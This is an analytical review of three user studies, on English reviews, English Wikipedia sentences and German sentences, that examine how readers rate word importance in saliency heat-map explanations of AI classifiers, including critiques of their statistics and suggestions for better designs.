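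Words in longer sentences received lower ratings than words in shorter ones. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of colours in longer sentences. The shades are random, so the darkest one tends to be darker when there are more words. The highest score averages 0.75 among three tokens and 0.91 among ten. They argue that readers hesitate to give very high ratings because the screen doesn't show them the strongest possible red, and that a wide range of shades makes them more hesitant.

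A wider range of shades could also make high ratings easier for words that really are dark, because a sentence with ten shades gives the reader a better idea of the strongest red than a sentence with three. The fall in ratings could instead come from a belief that each word contributes less when there are more of them. The participant who wrote that the single word "best" ought to be important was reasoning this way. The study has no sentences in which the number of words changes while the range of colours stays the same, though the researchers could have created some by choosing the scores differently.

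### Replacing the model's view with one's own

The curve for sentiment polarity is a shallow U, with ratings lowest for slightly positive words and higher for strongly negative and strongly positive ones. So "horrible" and "wonderful" would tend to get higher ratings than "table" at the same shade of red. The dictionary scores the basic form of each word regardless of context, so "good" in "not good" still counts as positive.

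Schuff and colleagues interpret the bowl as a sign that participants answered an easier question than the one on the screen. It is easier for people to say which words they would use to judge a review than which words an unfamiliar model relied on. Psychologists use the term attribute substitution for cases where people replace a quantity that is hard to assess with one that comes to mind easily, often without noticing.

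The comments only partly fit this explanation. The participant who gave the red full stop in "Room was amazing ." a 3 openly lowered the rating because of doubts about the word. The participant who commented on "best" did the opposite, mentioning an opinion but setting it aside in favour of the colour. Both participants were aware of the conflict, whereas strict substitution would leave little trace in a comment. The full stop also has no emotional charge, so it illustrates the influence of personal opinion in general, not the bowl-shaped curve.

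A more charitable interpretation is that participants were reasoning about the model. They knew that the AI was supposed to separate positive from negative reviews, and it is reasonable to expect such a system to rely on emotional words. Someone who combines this expectation with the colour may doubt the explanation rather than confuse the model with themselves, and with random colours that doubt was justified. To separate the two interpretations, a study could ask each person how important a word is to them and how important they expect it to be to the model. It could also describe an AI with an unusual task, such as guessing which device the reviewer typed on. Emotional words should then lose their advantage if participants reason about the model, but keep it if they rely on their own reading of the review.

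Sentiment also has the weakest statistical support of the six significant factors. Schuff's dissertation explains that each test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the risk of at least one grows with the number of tests. The English model has ten tests of single factors and 28 of interactions. If no effect existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{38}$, or about 86%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0013 here. The other five factors easily meet this threshold, but sentiment (p = 0.0065) doesn't, and it would narrowly fail even if only the ten single-factor tests were counted (threshold 0.005). Bonferroni is strict, so this doesn't refute the effect, but it would be unwise to rely on the English ratings alone as evidence for it.

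### Factors without a clear effect of their own

Schuff and colleagues expected a word's position to matter because people viewing pictures of natural scenes tend to look at the centre, but they found no sign that it did. Their sentences had at most 11 tokens, which a reader can take in almost at a glance, so a centre effect would have had little chance to appear.

Word frequency had no significant effect on its own either, but it interacts significantly with word length, saliency score (F = 1.83, p = 0.0004) and display index (F = 1.78, p = 0.0001). The interaction with word length has the highest F value of all 28 interactions. Frequency therefore seems to change how other factors affect the ratings. If it raises ratings for some words and lowers them for others, its overall effect can average out to zero. Word position interacts significantly only with sentence length (F = 0.85, p = 0.0067),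 which makes sense because the fifth word is the last in one review and in the middle of another.

Of the 28 interactions, 11 are significant at the 5% level, far more than the one or two expected by chance. None of them involves sentiment polarity, so there is no clear evidence that the advantage of emotional words varies with the shade of red or fades as participants gain experience with the display.

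The non-significant results for capitalization and grammatical relation are only weak evidence that these factors have no effect. Fully capitalized words are rare in ordinary reviews. The 150 sentences also have to cover 36 types of grammatical relation, and a joint test of so many types can miss a difference that concerns only one or two of them. Both factors were significant in the later German study.

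### How much participants differed

The personal adjustments have by far the largest F values in the model, at 10,641 for the random intercepts and 6,594 for the random slopes. These values are not directly comparable with the 728.9 for the saliency score because they come from tests of a different kind of term. The effective degrees of freedom are easier to interpret. They are 48.1 out of a possible 49 for the intercepts and 48.1 out of 50 for the slopes, which means that the model hardly pulled participants towards a common average, as it would have done if their ratings had been more alike. Participants therefore differed very clearly, both in how high they rated words overall and in how strongly their ratings responded to the colour.

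The sentences differed much less. Their intercepts have almost 0 effective degrees of freedom (p = 0.93), and their slopes are not significant either (p = 0.23). After accounting for the ten factors, the model gave no evidence that any group of reviews received unusually high or low ratings.

A weak response to colour can have several causes. One participant might rank the shades perfectly but use only the ratings from 3 to 5, while another might use all seven ratings but follow personal opinion half the time. Both would get a shallow slope, although only the second has a problem with the explanation. Comparing the order of each participant's ratings with the order of the scores would help to tell such cases apart, because the two orders would still match almost exactly for the first participant.

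The slopes in the model apply only to the saliency score, while word length, sentence length, sentiment and display index each have one curve for all participants. If ten of the 50 participants gave emotional words much higher ratings and the other 40 ignored sentiment, the model would show a small effect for everyone. Schuff and colleagues suspect that influences such as sentiment vary more between individuals, and they suggest estimating each person's values while they use the display. A small average distortion of 0.3 rating points could therefore be a minor nuisance for every reader or a serious misreading by a few.

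## The Wikipedia study: how highlighted neighbouring words change a rating

The review study showed that readers judge a word's colour against the other colours in its sentence, but it treated all those other words alike. The words directly beside the rated one may matter more. In "headquartered in New York since its IPO", a reader who looks at "York" also sees "New", and probably thinks of the two as one name. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Alon Jacovi, Hendrik Schuff and three colleagues tested whether the rating of "York" changes with the colour of "New" when the colour of "York" stays the same. The rating changed by a small amount when the scores were random, but the pattern was different when they came from a real model.

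The rating question and the red colouring were the same as in the review study. The 150 sentences came from Wikipedia, where names and fixed expressions are common, as in "WGTA surrendered its license to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on November 3, 2014." The researchers told participants that an AI was deciding whether each sentence was fact or non-fact. One group of Mechanical Turk workers saw random scores. It had 64 people after the researchers excluded 12 for failing attention checks. A separate group of 36 workers saw SHAP values for bart-large-mnli, a public language model that served as the fact checker.

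### Which pairs count as a phrase

The researchers combined a grammatical test with a statistical one to distinguish neighbouring words that belong together, such as "New" and "York", from those that don't, such as "York" and "since".

The grammatical test uses a parse tree, a diagram of how words group into larger units. A program called Stanza drew one for each sentence. Part of the tree for the example looks like this:

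```
   ┌─────┴─────┐
  in       ┌───┴───┐
          New     York
```

"New York" passes the test because one step up from either word leads to the same point. "in New" fails because one step up from "in" leads to a higher point than one step up from "New". The test also accepts "the city" and even "a retired", which is only a fragment of a phrase.

The statistical test measures how strongly two words attract each other in a collection of 7 million Wikipedia sentences. For "ice hockey", let $n_{11}$ be the number of times "hockey" follows "ice", $n_{12}$ the number of times another word follows "ice", $n_{21}$ the number of times "hockey" follows another word, and $n_{22}$ the number of all remaining pairs. The measure, phi squared, is the squared correlation between the two words:

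$$\varphi^2 = \frac{(n_{11}n_{22} - n_{12}n_{21})^2}{(n_{11}+n_{12})(n_{21}+n_{22})(n_{11}+n_{21})(n_{12}+n_{22})}$$

In an invented example, a million word pairs include 100 that start with "ice", 80 that end with "hockey" and 60 that do both, so phi squared is about 0.45. In the same million, 30,000 pairs start with "of", 60,000 end with "the" and 9,000 do both. "Of the" is 150 times as frequent as "ice hockey", but its phi squared is only about 0.03 because "of" and "the" each pair with many other words.

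Both tests are needed because phi squared is high for "is a" and "has been", which are not grammatical units, and the tree doesn't distinguish "ice hockey" from "the city". A pair therefore counts as a phrase only if it passes the grammatical test and its phi squared reaches the 87.5th percentile. All other pairs count as unrelated, although some, such as "in New", are grammatically connected.

### Adding the neighbours to the model

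The researchers used the same kind of ordinal GAMM as in the review study and added terms for the neighbours. Let $s$ be the score of the rated word, and let $d_L$ and $d_R$ be the scores of its left and right neighbours minus $s$. The expected latent value $\eta$ then gains two terms:

$$\eta = \dots + f_{L,a}(d_L, s) + f_{R,b}(d_R, s)$$

The labels $a$ and $b$ can each be "phrase" or "unrelated", so there are four functions. Each rating uses two of them. If "New" scores 0.9, "York" 0.5 and "since" 0.2, the rating of "York" uses the left phrase function with a difference of 0.4 and the right unrelated function with a difference of −0.3. Each function is a smooth surface because a darker neighbour might affect a pale word differently from a dark one.

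The model also keeps the earlier single factors, apart from sentiment polarity, which is missing from the published tables. The researchers left out the 28 interactions between those factors because they made the model unstable.

### Assimilation and contrast

A neighbour can change a rating in two directions. In assimilation, the rating moves towards the neighbour's colour, so a dark neighbour makes a word seem more important. In contrast, the rating moves away from it, so a dark neighbour makes the word seem less important. Suppose that "York" always has a score of 0.5 and gets an average rating of 4.0 when its neighbours have the same shade. With invented ratings, the two effects could look like this:

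| Neighbour's score | "York" with assimilation to "New" | "York" with contrast to "since" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

With random scores, the study found that left neighbours from the same phrase pulled a word's rating towards their own scores, as long as the word had a medium score of 0.25 to 0.75. Unrelated neighbours on either side pushed the rating away from their scores. Right neighbours from the same phrase had no detectable effect.

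| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | assimilation (F = 0.51, p = 0.038) | no clear effect (p = 0.49) |
| Left, unrelated | contrast (F = 1.50, p = 0.002) | no clear effect (p = 0.37) |
| Right, same phrase | no clear effect (p = 0.578) | mixed (F = 1.09, p = 0.01) |
| Right, unrelated | contrast (F = 0.47, p = 0.049) | no clear effect (F = 0.20, p = 0.06) |

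As with saliency rank in the review study, the words themselves are unlikely to have caused these effects, because the colours were random. However, in the random-score group, only the contrast from unrelated left neighbours meets the threshold of 0.0125 set by the Bonferroni correction for four tests. The assimilation within phrases, the more interesting finding, is not significant at that threshold.

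The researchers also compared the surfaces directly and found regions where those for left and right neighbours differ significantly, and others where those for phrases and unrelated pairs do. They suggest that reading direction plays a part, since readers of English have already seen the left neighbour when they reach the rated word. But English phrases also tend to end with their main word, as in "New York", "ice hockey" and "Tokyo Marathon". When the neighbour belongs to the same phrase, the difference between left and right could therefore be a difference between the last and first words of the phrase. Repeating the study in a language that puts adjectives after nouns could help separate the two explanations.

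### A different pattern with SHAP scores

With SHAP scores, only right neighbours from the same phrase had a significant effect on ratings. They produced assimilation when the rated word had a low score and contrast when it had a medium score. Left neighbours, which had the strongest effect with random scores, had no detectable effect here.

The researchers count this as confirmation that left and right neighbours have unequal influence. That is true in a weak sense, because the sides were unequal in both groups, but the side that mattered within phrases differed between them. If reading direction caused the inequality, the same side should have mattered in both groups.

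The researchers suspect that the change comes from dependencies between SHAP values. A random score for "New" is unrelated to the score for "York", whereas a real model may rely on both words together and give them related scores. Certain colour combinations then occur mainly with certain words, a problem that random scores avoid. SHAP values are also fixed for a given sentence and model, so participants presumably saw the same colours for the same sentence. Together, the 36 participants therefore saw far fewer colour combinations than the 64 who saw random scores. The smaller group might explain why some effects disappeared, but it doesn't explain why a new one appeared on the other side.

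### Other definitions of a phrase

The top eighth is an arbitrary limit, and phi squared is one of many measures. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis of the random-score group with other thresholds and three other measures, and they report similar patterns throughout. They published full test results for two of these variants:

| Neighbour | Phi squared, 87.5% | Phi squared, 25% | MI-like measure, 87.5% |
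|---|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | p = 0.038 | p = 0.015 | p = 0.082 |
| Left, unrelated | p = 0.002 | p = 0.003 | p = 0.001 |
| Right, same phrase | p = 0.578 | p = 0.836 | p = 0.249 |
| Right, unrelated | p = 0.049 | p = 0.021 | p = 0.048 |

The contrast effects stay significant at the 5% level in every column, but the assimilation effect is no longer significant with the MI-like measure, a variant of mutual information that also rates how strongly two words attract each other. With the Jaccard index, the surface for left phrase neighbours spans only about 0.2 latent units, compared with about 1 unit for phi squared. The lower threshold of 25% gives a clearer result, perhaps only because more pairs then count as phrases and the surface is estimated from more ratings.

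All these variants reuse the same ratings, so they can't show whether new participants would respond the same way. The researchers also chose phi squared and the 87.5% threshold partly because no other combination fit the ratings better, which makes the resulting p values somewhat too small.

### How much a neighbour matters

For random scores, raising a word's own score from 0.25 to 0.75 increases its expected latent value by about 5 to 6.5 units. The surface for left phrase neighbours spans about 1 unit between its lowest and highest marked levels. The surfaces for unrelated neighbours span about 0.6 units on the left and 0.3 on the right. The largest of these effects is therefore similar to that of changing the word's own score by about 0.1, for example from 0.5 to 0.6. In the review study, one rating step corresponded to roughly 2 latent units. If the same holds here, an extreme change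 in the colour of "New" would move the rating of "York" by about half a step, and an ordinary change would move it much less.

The increase ranges from 5 to 6.5 units depending on the left neighbour, which the researchers take as evidence that a neighbour's influence depends on the rated word's own score. But their comparison covers differences from −1 to 1, many of which can't occur for a word with a given score. A word with a score of 0.75 can have a neighbour at most 0.25 darker, and a word with a score of 0.25 can have one at most 0.25 paler, so only differences between −0.25 and 0.25 are possible for both. Outside that range, the comparison relies on extrapolation for at least one of the two words.

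The SHAP results suggest a much larger effect. The surface for right phrase neighbours spans about 2.5 units, while raising a word's own score from 0.25 to 0.75 adds roughly 1 to 4.5 units. If these figures are right, a neighbour could matter almost as much as the word's own colour. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from the smaller group and from scores that depend on the words.

### An explanation borrowed from social psychology

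The terms "assimilation" and "contrast" come from research on how people judge others. Förster, Liberman and Kuschel (2008), in *The Effect of Global Versus Local Processing Styles on Assimilation Versus Contrast*, built on the idea that a judgement shifts towards a piece of information when people include it in the same category as what they are judging (assimilation), and away from it when they exclude it (contrast). They proposed that people are more likely to include the information when they attend to the whole, and to exclude it when they attend to details.

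If this explanation applies to highlights, a reader who sees "New York" as a whole would attribute some of the importance of "New" to "York", but would see "since" as separate and use it as a comparison. This fits the random scores reasonably well, except that right neighbours from the same phrase should have had the same effect as left ones. To fit the SHAP scores, left and right neighbours would have to swap roles. The researchers didn't measure whether participants attended to wholes or details, so they could fit the explanation to either pattern after seeing it.

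The psychological evidence is also open to doubt. *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 64)* (Replication Index, 2018) discusses an experiment of this type, in which researchers primed some participants with the idea of aggression. When participants attended to the whole, the average rating was 6.53 with the prime and 4.15 without it. When they attended to details, it was 2.86 with the prime and 4.62 without it. Replication Index regards such extremely large effects as a reason for concern.

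There are simpler explanations. Visual perception alone could produce both the contrast effect and the effect of saliency rank. Assimilation within phrases could be a deliberate inference. Participants rated how important "York" was to the model, and someone who sees that "New" mattered a great deal may reasonably conclude that the model was using the city's name. The score for "York" doesn't support that conclusion, but a participant could reach it while seeing the colour correctly.

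### Which earlier effects returned

The study also gave the researchers a chance to check earlier findings on new texts. They report that word length, display index, capitalization and grammatical relation again had significant effects, with both random and SHAP scores. Their tables support only part of this:

| Factor | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | p < 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 |
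| Display index | p < 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 |
| Capitalization | p = 0.042 | p = 0.71 |
| Grammatical relation | p < 0.0001 | unclear |
| Saliency rank | p = 0.115 | p = 0.002 |
| Sentence length | p = 0.425 | p = 0.98 |
| Word frequency | p = 0.844 | p = 0.64 |
| Word position | p = 0.177 | p = 0.19 |

The value of 0.71 contradicts the statement that capitalization mattered with SHAP scores, and even the random-score result is only just significant. Capitalization and grammatical relation had no clear effect in the English review study either, so the earlier evidence for both came from the German study.

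The entry for grammatical relation with SHAP scores is probably a copying error. It lists 34.59 effective degrees of freedom out of 36 and an F value of 8,468, which makes no sense beside the F value of 2.92 for the same factor with random scores. These numbers do fit the random slopes of 36 participants, but the row for those slopes exactly repeats the numbers for the 64 participants in the other group. Someone seems to have put the numbers for the 36 participants in the grammatical relation row, which leaves no usable result for that factor. Schuff's dissertation repeats both the table and the claim.

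Saliency rank is significant with SHAP scores, as it was in the English review study, yet the researchers don't list it among the reproduced effects. The effect is absent with random scores, possibly because the sentences are longer. When scores are random, a word's score nearly determines its rank in a long sentence. For a word with a score of 0.5, the normalised rank has a standard deviation of 0.2 in a sentence of five tokens, but only 0.11 in a sentence of twenty. Rank then adds little information beyond the score. The new neighbour terms may also absorb part of the effect, since a word that is darker than both neighbours tends to be among the darker words in the sentence.

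Only the effects of word length and display index clearly replicated in both groups. The published plots cover only the neighbour terms, so they don't show whether ratings rose with word length and practice, as they had in the review study.

### The number of ratings doesn't add up

The 9,489 ratings reported for the random-score analysis don't match the study's other figures. The 64 participants each rated 150 words, which makes 9,600 ratings. The researchers say they removed 1.8% of the ratings because of completion time or very long words, and another 11.7% because the rated word was the first or last in its sentence and lacked a neighbour on one side. That should leave about 8,300. The same exclusions applied to all 76 recruits would leave about 9,900.

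If 9,489 is correct, the researchers removed only about 1% of the ratings, and many words at the edge of a sentence must have stayed in the analysis even though they lack a neighbour on one side. If the percentages are correct, the stated total is wrong and the results may be unaffected. The researchers released their data and code, so someone could settle this by rerunning the analysis.

The researchers also appear to have misdescribed their time filter. They write that they removed ratings that took less than a minute because these were implausibly fast. But if every rating took at least a minute, 150 ratings would take at least two and a half hours, so this filter would probably have removed far more than 1.8% of the ratings. Schuff and colleagues, whose procedure the researchers say they followed, removed ratings that took a minute or longer.

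### Scoring phrases instead of words

The researchers question whether explanations should keep showing importance word by word, and they point to methods that score larger units. If "New York" had one score and one patch of colour, "New" could no longer distort the rating of "York". The review participant who found "it" meaningless outside "care of it" would presumably have preferred a single score for the whole phrase.

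*Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) describes one such method, designed to help people find differences in meaning between a text and its translation. It pairs matching phrases in the two sentences and erases one pair at a time. If erasing a pair raises the model's equivalence score for the sentences by more than a set margin, the pair becomes a candidate for highlighting. The method selects a candidate whose removal leads to a high score, with a bonus for short phrases so that it doesn't highlight half the sentence.

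Giving each phrase a single score would address only the less certain of the two neighbour effects. The random-score group provides stronger evidence for the other effect, contrast between unrelated neighbours, which could still occur between adjacent coloured phrases. Phrases would also create larger patches of colour than single words, which might make them seem more important, as longer words did in the review study. A single score would hide cases in which the model relied on "New" but not "York". The researchers didn't test a phrase display, so it is unknown whether readers would interpret one more accurately.

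Another option is to colour fewer words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, most participants judged word highlighting negatively, and some asked for more selective highlights with less visual noise, though a few valued highlights for quick reading. With fewer coloured words, a highlighted word would more often have uncoloured neighbours. The contrast might make it seem more important than its score indicates, but this would affect most highlighted words similarly, so it would distort comparisons between them less.

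## The German study: what changes with language, task and text

The review study and the Wikipedia study both used English sentences. To test whether their first results held elsewhere, Schuff and colleagues repeated the review study in German and changed the imagined AI's task to fact-checking. They recruited 25 German speakers from a pool covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each participant rated one word in each of 150 sentences, giving 3,750 ratings. The display was again a heat map with random scores.

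Word length, sentence length and display index affected the ratings again. Saliency rank no longer had a clear effect, while word position, capitalization and grammatical relation now did. The researchers changed much more than the language, so these new effects may not be due to German, even though it capitalizes every noun and often puts verbs at the end.

### Translated sentences and an AI that checks facts

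The sentences came from the German part of PUD, a collection of news and Wikipedia sentences in many languages. Universal Dependencies, the project that publishes the collection, states in *UD German PUD* that 750 of the 1,000 sentences were originally English and the rest were German, French, Italian or Spanish. Professional translators produced several of the other versions, but not the German one. Participants therefore probably read mostly translated German, which may follow English phrasing more closely than German usually does.

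The sentences were also longer. The English reviews had at most 11 tokens, whereas the eight German sentences that Schuff and colleagues print have 9 to 18. The average across PUD is 21. The researchers say that they repeated the study identically, so they presumably removed sentences with repeated words again, which would exclude most long sentences because these usually repeat a comma or "die". They presumably also removed sentences containing words that the treebank divides in two, such as "im" ("in the") and "zum" ("to the"), which are far more common in German than "it's" is in English. None of the eight printed sentences contains a repeated or divided word. The sampled sentences were therefore probably shorter and simpler than those in PUD as a whole.

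Fact checking is a less convincing task for such sentences than sentiment classification was for reviews. One of the sentences is "Der Kunde kann die Forderung nach Veränderung verstärken" ("The customer can reinforce the demand for change"). Nobody can say whether this is true without knowing which customer it refers to. Participants who couldn't imagine what the AI's decisions were based on may have relied on general ideas about which words matter in a sentence.

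One participant wrote that they gave a verb a 5 because it gives the sentence its meaning, and another item a 1 because it was "only a grammatical marking". Neither comment mentions the colour. Another participant gave a full stop a 2 and wrote that the AI had rated the symbol too highly, so this person had noticed the colour and disagreed with it. Schuff and colleagues report numerous comments that mix personal opinion with the displayed importance. The eight they print come from only three people, and five of those eight are from the participant who commented on the verb.

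### Three studies side by side

The English Wikipedia study is a useful comparison because its AI also supposedly checked facts. Its sentences were about as long as the German ones. The researchers report that 11.7% of the ratings concerned the first or last word of a sentence, and a randomly chosen word is first or last that often when sentences have about 17 tokens. The table gives the p values for the three groups that saw random scores:

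| Factor | English reviews | German | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Word length | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Display index | 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Sentence length | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.43 |
| Saliency rank | < 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Word position | 0.79 | 0.0002 | 0.18 |
| Capitalization | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.042 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.24 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
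| Word frequency | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

The German model does not include sentiment polarity. It has nine tests of single factors and 21 of interactions, so the Bonferroni correction requires a p value below 0.0017. All seven significant factors meet this threshold, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any of them.

The colour again had by far the largest influence. In Schuff's plots, the curve for the saliency score covers about 10 latent units from white to full red, a narrower range than in English. The plots for word length, display index, sentence length and word position each cover only 2 to 2.5 units, even with their uncertainty bands.

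Sentence length had nearly the same effect in German as in the English reviews, with lower ratings in longer sentences. The Wikipedia study, also in English, did not show this effect, but probably not because of the language. The five sentences from that study printed in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* all have 14 to 16 words. If the others were similar, their lengths varied too little to show an effect.

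### Why saliency rank may have disappeared

Saliency rank had a clear effect in the short English reviews but not in the longer German or Wikipedia sentences, a pattern that matches sentence length better than language. As in the Wikipedia study, rank adds little information beyond the score when sentences are long and the colours are random.

By a rough calculation, longer sentences and half as many ratings made the German estimate about 2.3 times less precise than the one in the review study. An effect as strong as the English one would probably still have been visible, so the German effect was probably weaker. That makes sense if people find it harder to compare a word with fourteen others than with four.

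Saliency rank may still have had some effect. Its interaction with saliency score is significant at the 5% level in German (p = 0.014), though not after the Bonferroni correction, so rank might have mattered at some shades of red and not at others.

### Longer words and a faster learning curve

In the English reviews, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German they rose until about 15 letters and then levelled off. Schuff and colleagues attribute the difference to German having longer words overall and to the way it forms compounds. "Wasserkraftwerken" in one of the sentences is a single word with 17 letters, where English might use three words, "hydroelectric power plants". In a heat map with invented scores, the two versions look like this:

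```
Wasserkraftwerken
▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒

hydroelectric  power  plants
▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒  ░░░░░  ▓▓▓▓▓▓
```

The German reader sees one long patch of colour with a single score, while the English reader sees three patches, each with its own score. For the English reader, a question about "power" concerns only the short middle patch.

If a larger coloured area makes a word seem more important, ratings should keep rising with word length. The German curve fits this idea somewhat better than the English one because it doesn't turn down, but its ratings stop rising after 15 letters. Readers may judge a word's length against what is usual in the text. Eight letters is fairly long for a short English review, but a word has to be longer to stand out in a German news sentence. The ends of both curves are also based on few ratings, since very long words are rare in either language.

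The English Wikipedia study is weak evidence that the downturn isn't typical of English. Its word-length curve bends less than the other two, with 1.64 effective degrees of freedom compared with 2.54 for the English reviews and 2.04 for German. This number alone doesn't show where the curve bends.

With practice, the German ratings rose at first and levelled off after about half of the 150 sentences, whereas the English ratings were still rising at the end. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants got used to the colours faster because longer sentences showed them more coloured words. The token counts are compatible with this explanation. If German sentences averaged 15 tokens, participants had seen about 1,100 coloured tokens when the ratings levelled off. With an average of five tokens per review, the English participants saw only 750 in the whole experiment and would have needed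 about 225 reviews to see as many.

The relation between colour and rating changed during the English experiment, but the German data show no such change (p = 0.58). This result is harder to reconcile with the researchers' explanation that ratings rose because people were cautious at first, since the ratings of dark words should then have risen most. The rise looks more like a general drift towards higher ratings, although a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

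### What a capital letter is worth

In the German model, a capital first letter raises the expected latent value by an estimated 0.41 compared with a word in lower case, and full capitals raise it by an estimated 1.91. Interpreting these values requires converting them into ratings with the German cut points, which are −1, 0.86, 2.42, 3.75, 5.53 and 7.67. These are closer together than the English cut points, so one rating step corresponds to about 1.7 latent units instead of 2.

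With the logistic noise that RDocumentation describes for this type of model, the average rating at an expected latent value $\eta$ is

$$\bar{y}(\eta) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\theta_k - \eta}} ,$$

because each term is the probability that the rating is higher than $k$. The result depends on where the word starts, so the table shows three starting points:

| Word in lower case | Average rating | With a capital first letter | All in capitals |
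|---|---|---|---|
| Pale ($\eta = 1$) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Medium ($\eta = 4$) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Dark ($\eta = 7$) | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

A capital first letter adds about a quarter of a rating point to a pale or medium word and less to a dark one, whose rating is already near the top of the scale. It has roughly the same effect as raising the saliency score from 0.50 to 0.54. Writing a medium word entirely in capitals adds about one point.

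The estimate for words in full capitals is very uncertain. Its standard error of 0.96 gives a 95% range of about 0.02 to 3.79 latent units, or from practically nothing to 1.9 rating points for a medium word. Such words are rare in ordinary text, and those in PUD are mostly abbreviations like "USA" and "BBC". Schuff and colleagues take the two estimates as confirmation that words in full capitals receive the highest ratings, followed by words with a capital first letter. But the estimates differ by only about one and a half standard errors, so the data don't establish that order.

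The effect of a capital first letter is much more certain, with a standard error of 0.12, but its cause is unclear. In German, a capital usually marks a noun, and nouns tend to carry more of a sentence's content, so participants may have responded to the larger letter or to the content. The model accounts for grammatical relation, but this doesn't fully separate nouns from other words. Both "den Hund" ("the dog") and "ihn" ("him") can be the object of a sentence, but only "den Hund" contains a capital. In English, capitals mainly mark names and the beginnings of sentences, so the same factor partly measures something else.

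Capitalization also had a statistically significant effect in the English Wikipedia study, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on German spelling. But the evidence is weak, because the effect appeared only in the group with random scores and was barely significant there.

### Numbers, dates and word position

The effect of grammatical relation is better evidence against an explanation based on language. It was clear in the German study and the English Wikipedia study, but absent in the English review study. The German and Wikipedia studies both used the fact-checking task and had longer sentences than the reviews.

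The German coefficients compare each relation with punctuation. The table shows the highest and lowest, with two common relations for comparison:

| Relation | Example | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time expression | "today" | 1.70 | 0.002 |
| Number | "one" | 1.39 | 0.0001 |
| Verb of a relative clause | "lives" in "a man who lives here" | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| Subject | "dog" in "the dog sleeps" | 0.44 | 0.06 |
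| Article | "the" | −0.16 | 0.44 |
| Indirect object | "me" in "she gave me the book" | −0.48 | 0.35 |
| Placeholder | "it" in "it is clear that he left" | −1.01 | 0.03 |
| Other clause attached to a noun | "sees" in "the issues as he sees them" | −1.22 | 0.06 |

Schuff and colleagues name the last relation and the indirect object as the two lowest, but their table puts the placeholder between them. Only the result for numbers meets the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0015 for 33 comparisons. Participants rate a number about 0.8 points higher than a punctuation mark of the same colour if both start from a medium latent value.

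The researchers suggest that times, numbers and embedded clauses matter more for judging facts than for judging sentiment. This is plausible for numbers, since "2900 kilowatts" is the kind of detail a fact checker would look up. The evidence for embedded clauses is mixed, because verbs of relative clauses have one of the highest coefficients and verbs of other clauses attached to nouns have the lowest. The Wikipedia study reports only a joint test of all relations, so it doesn't show whether numbers stood out there too.

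If the task is the reason, participants were using what they knew about fact checking to guess what the AI would rely on, which resembles the possible explanation for emotional words in the review study. Sentence length is another possible explanation. The longer sentences contain a greater variety of constructions, so there is more for a test of grammatical relations to detect. Reviews of up to 11 tokens have few relative clauses and probably few dates.

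Word position is the effect most likely to be specific to German, since it appeared in neither English study. Its curve has 2.44 effective degrees of freedom, so the ratings didn't simply rise or fall from the first word to the last. German often puts a participle or infinitive at the end, like "verstärken" in the sentence about the customer, and participants may have given these verbs extra weight. However, the Wikipedia researchers report removing ratings of first and last words, so an effect concentrated at the edges of a sentence would have been mostly undetectable in English.

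### Too many changes at once

The German study differed from the one on English reviews in language, task, genre and sentence length. It also had 25 participants instead of 50, drawn from a different pool. Any difference between the results could come from one of these changes or from a combination.

The smaller sample can explain why some effects disappeared, such as that of saliency rank, but it can't easily explain why new ones appeared. The effects of word position, capitalization and grammatical relation should have been harder to detect with half as many ratings, so they probably reflect a real difference in the texts, the task, the language or the people. The Wikipedia study removes some of these differences but adds others, such as the terms for neighbouring words and the missing interactions.

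Comparing p values also exaggerates the contrast between studies. Capitalization has a p value of 0.16 in the English reviews and 0.0005 in German, but its effect was not necessarily larger in German. The effect could have been equally large in both and harder to measure in the reviews, where fewer words are capitalized. To show that the languages differ, researchers would have to fit one model to both sets of ratings and test the difference between the two effects.

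### A design that would isolate language

PUD already contains the texts for a better comparison. Universal Dependencies' *UD English PUD* confirms that the English part has the same 1,000 sentences as the German part, in the same order. The English part has 21,051 tokens and the German part 21,001, so the average sentence length is almost the same. *Who is the root in a syntactic dependency structure?* (2025) similarly used PUD to keep content constant while comparing the grammar of 21 languages.

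Researchers could select 150 English-German sentence pairs and show the English sentences to 50 people and the German ones to another 50. To keep the content the same for both groups, they would have to drop a pair if either version broke a selection rule, for example because the German one contained "im". Both groups would see random scores, get the same description of the AI and pass the same attention checks. Recruiting both groups through the same platform would remove another difference, but English and German speakers may still differ in ways unrelated to language. A bilingual group that read half of the sentences in each language could serve as a check on this.

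One model would then estimate separate curves for English and German and test where they differ. For grammatical relations, a difference between the languages could reflect the labelling. Programs converted the labels in both languages from an older scheme, but the project's descriptions mention later manual correction only for English.

Translation remains a weakness because most of the German sentences are translated, while most of the English ones are originals. PUD records the original language of every sentence, so the researchers could include as many German originals as possible and check whether their results differ from those for the translated sentences.

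Researchers could also use the same sentences to separate the effect of language from that of task. Because the scores are random, they can change the task by changing a line in the instructions. They could tell half of each group that the AI checks facts and the other half that it distinguishes news from encyclopedia articles, a task that suits the contents of PUD. If only participants in the fact-checking half give numbers extra weight, the difference is due to the task. To test the effect of capitalization, the researchers could show some participants all the text in lower case. If German nouns kept their advantage, it would be because they are nouns, not because they are capitalized.

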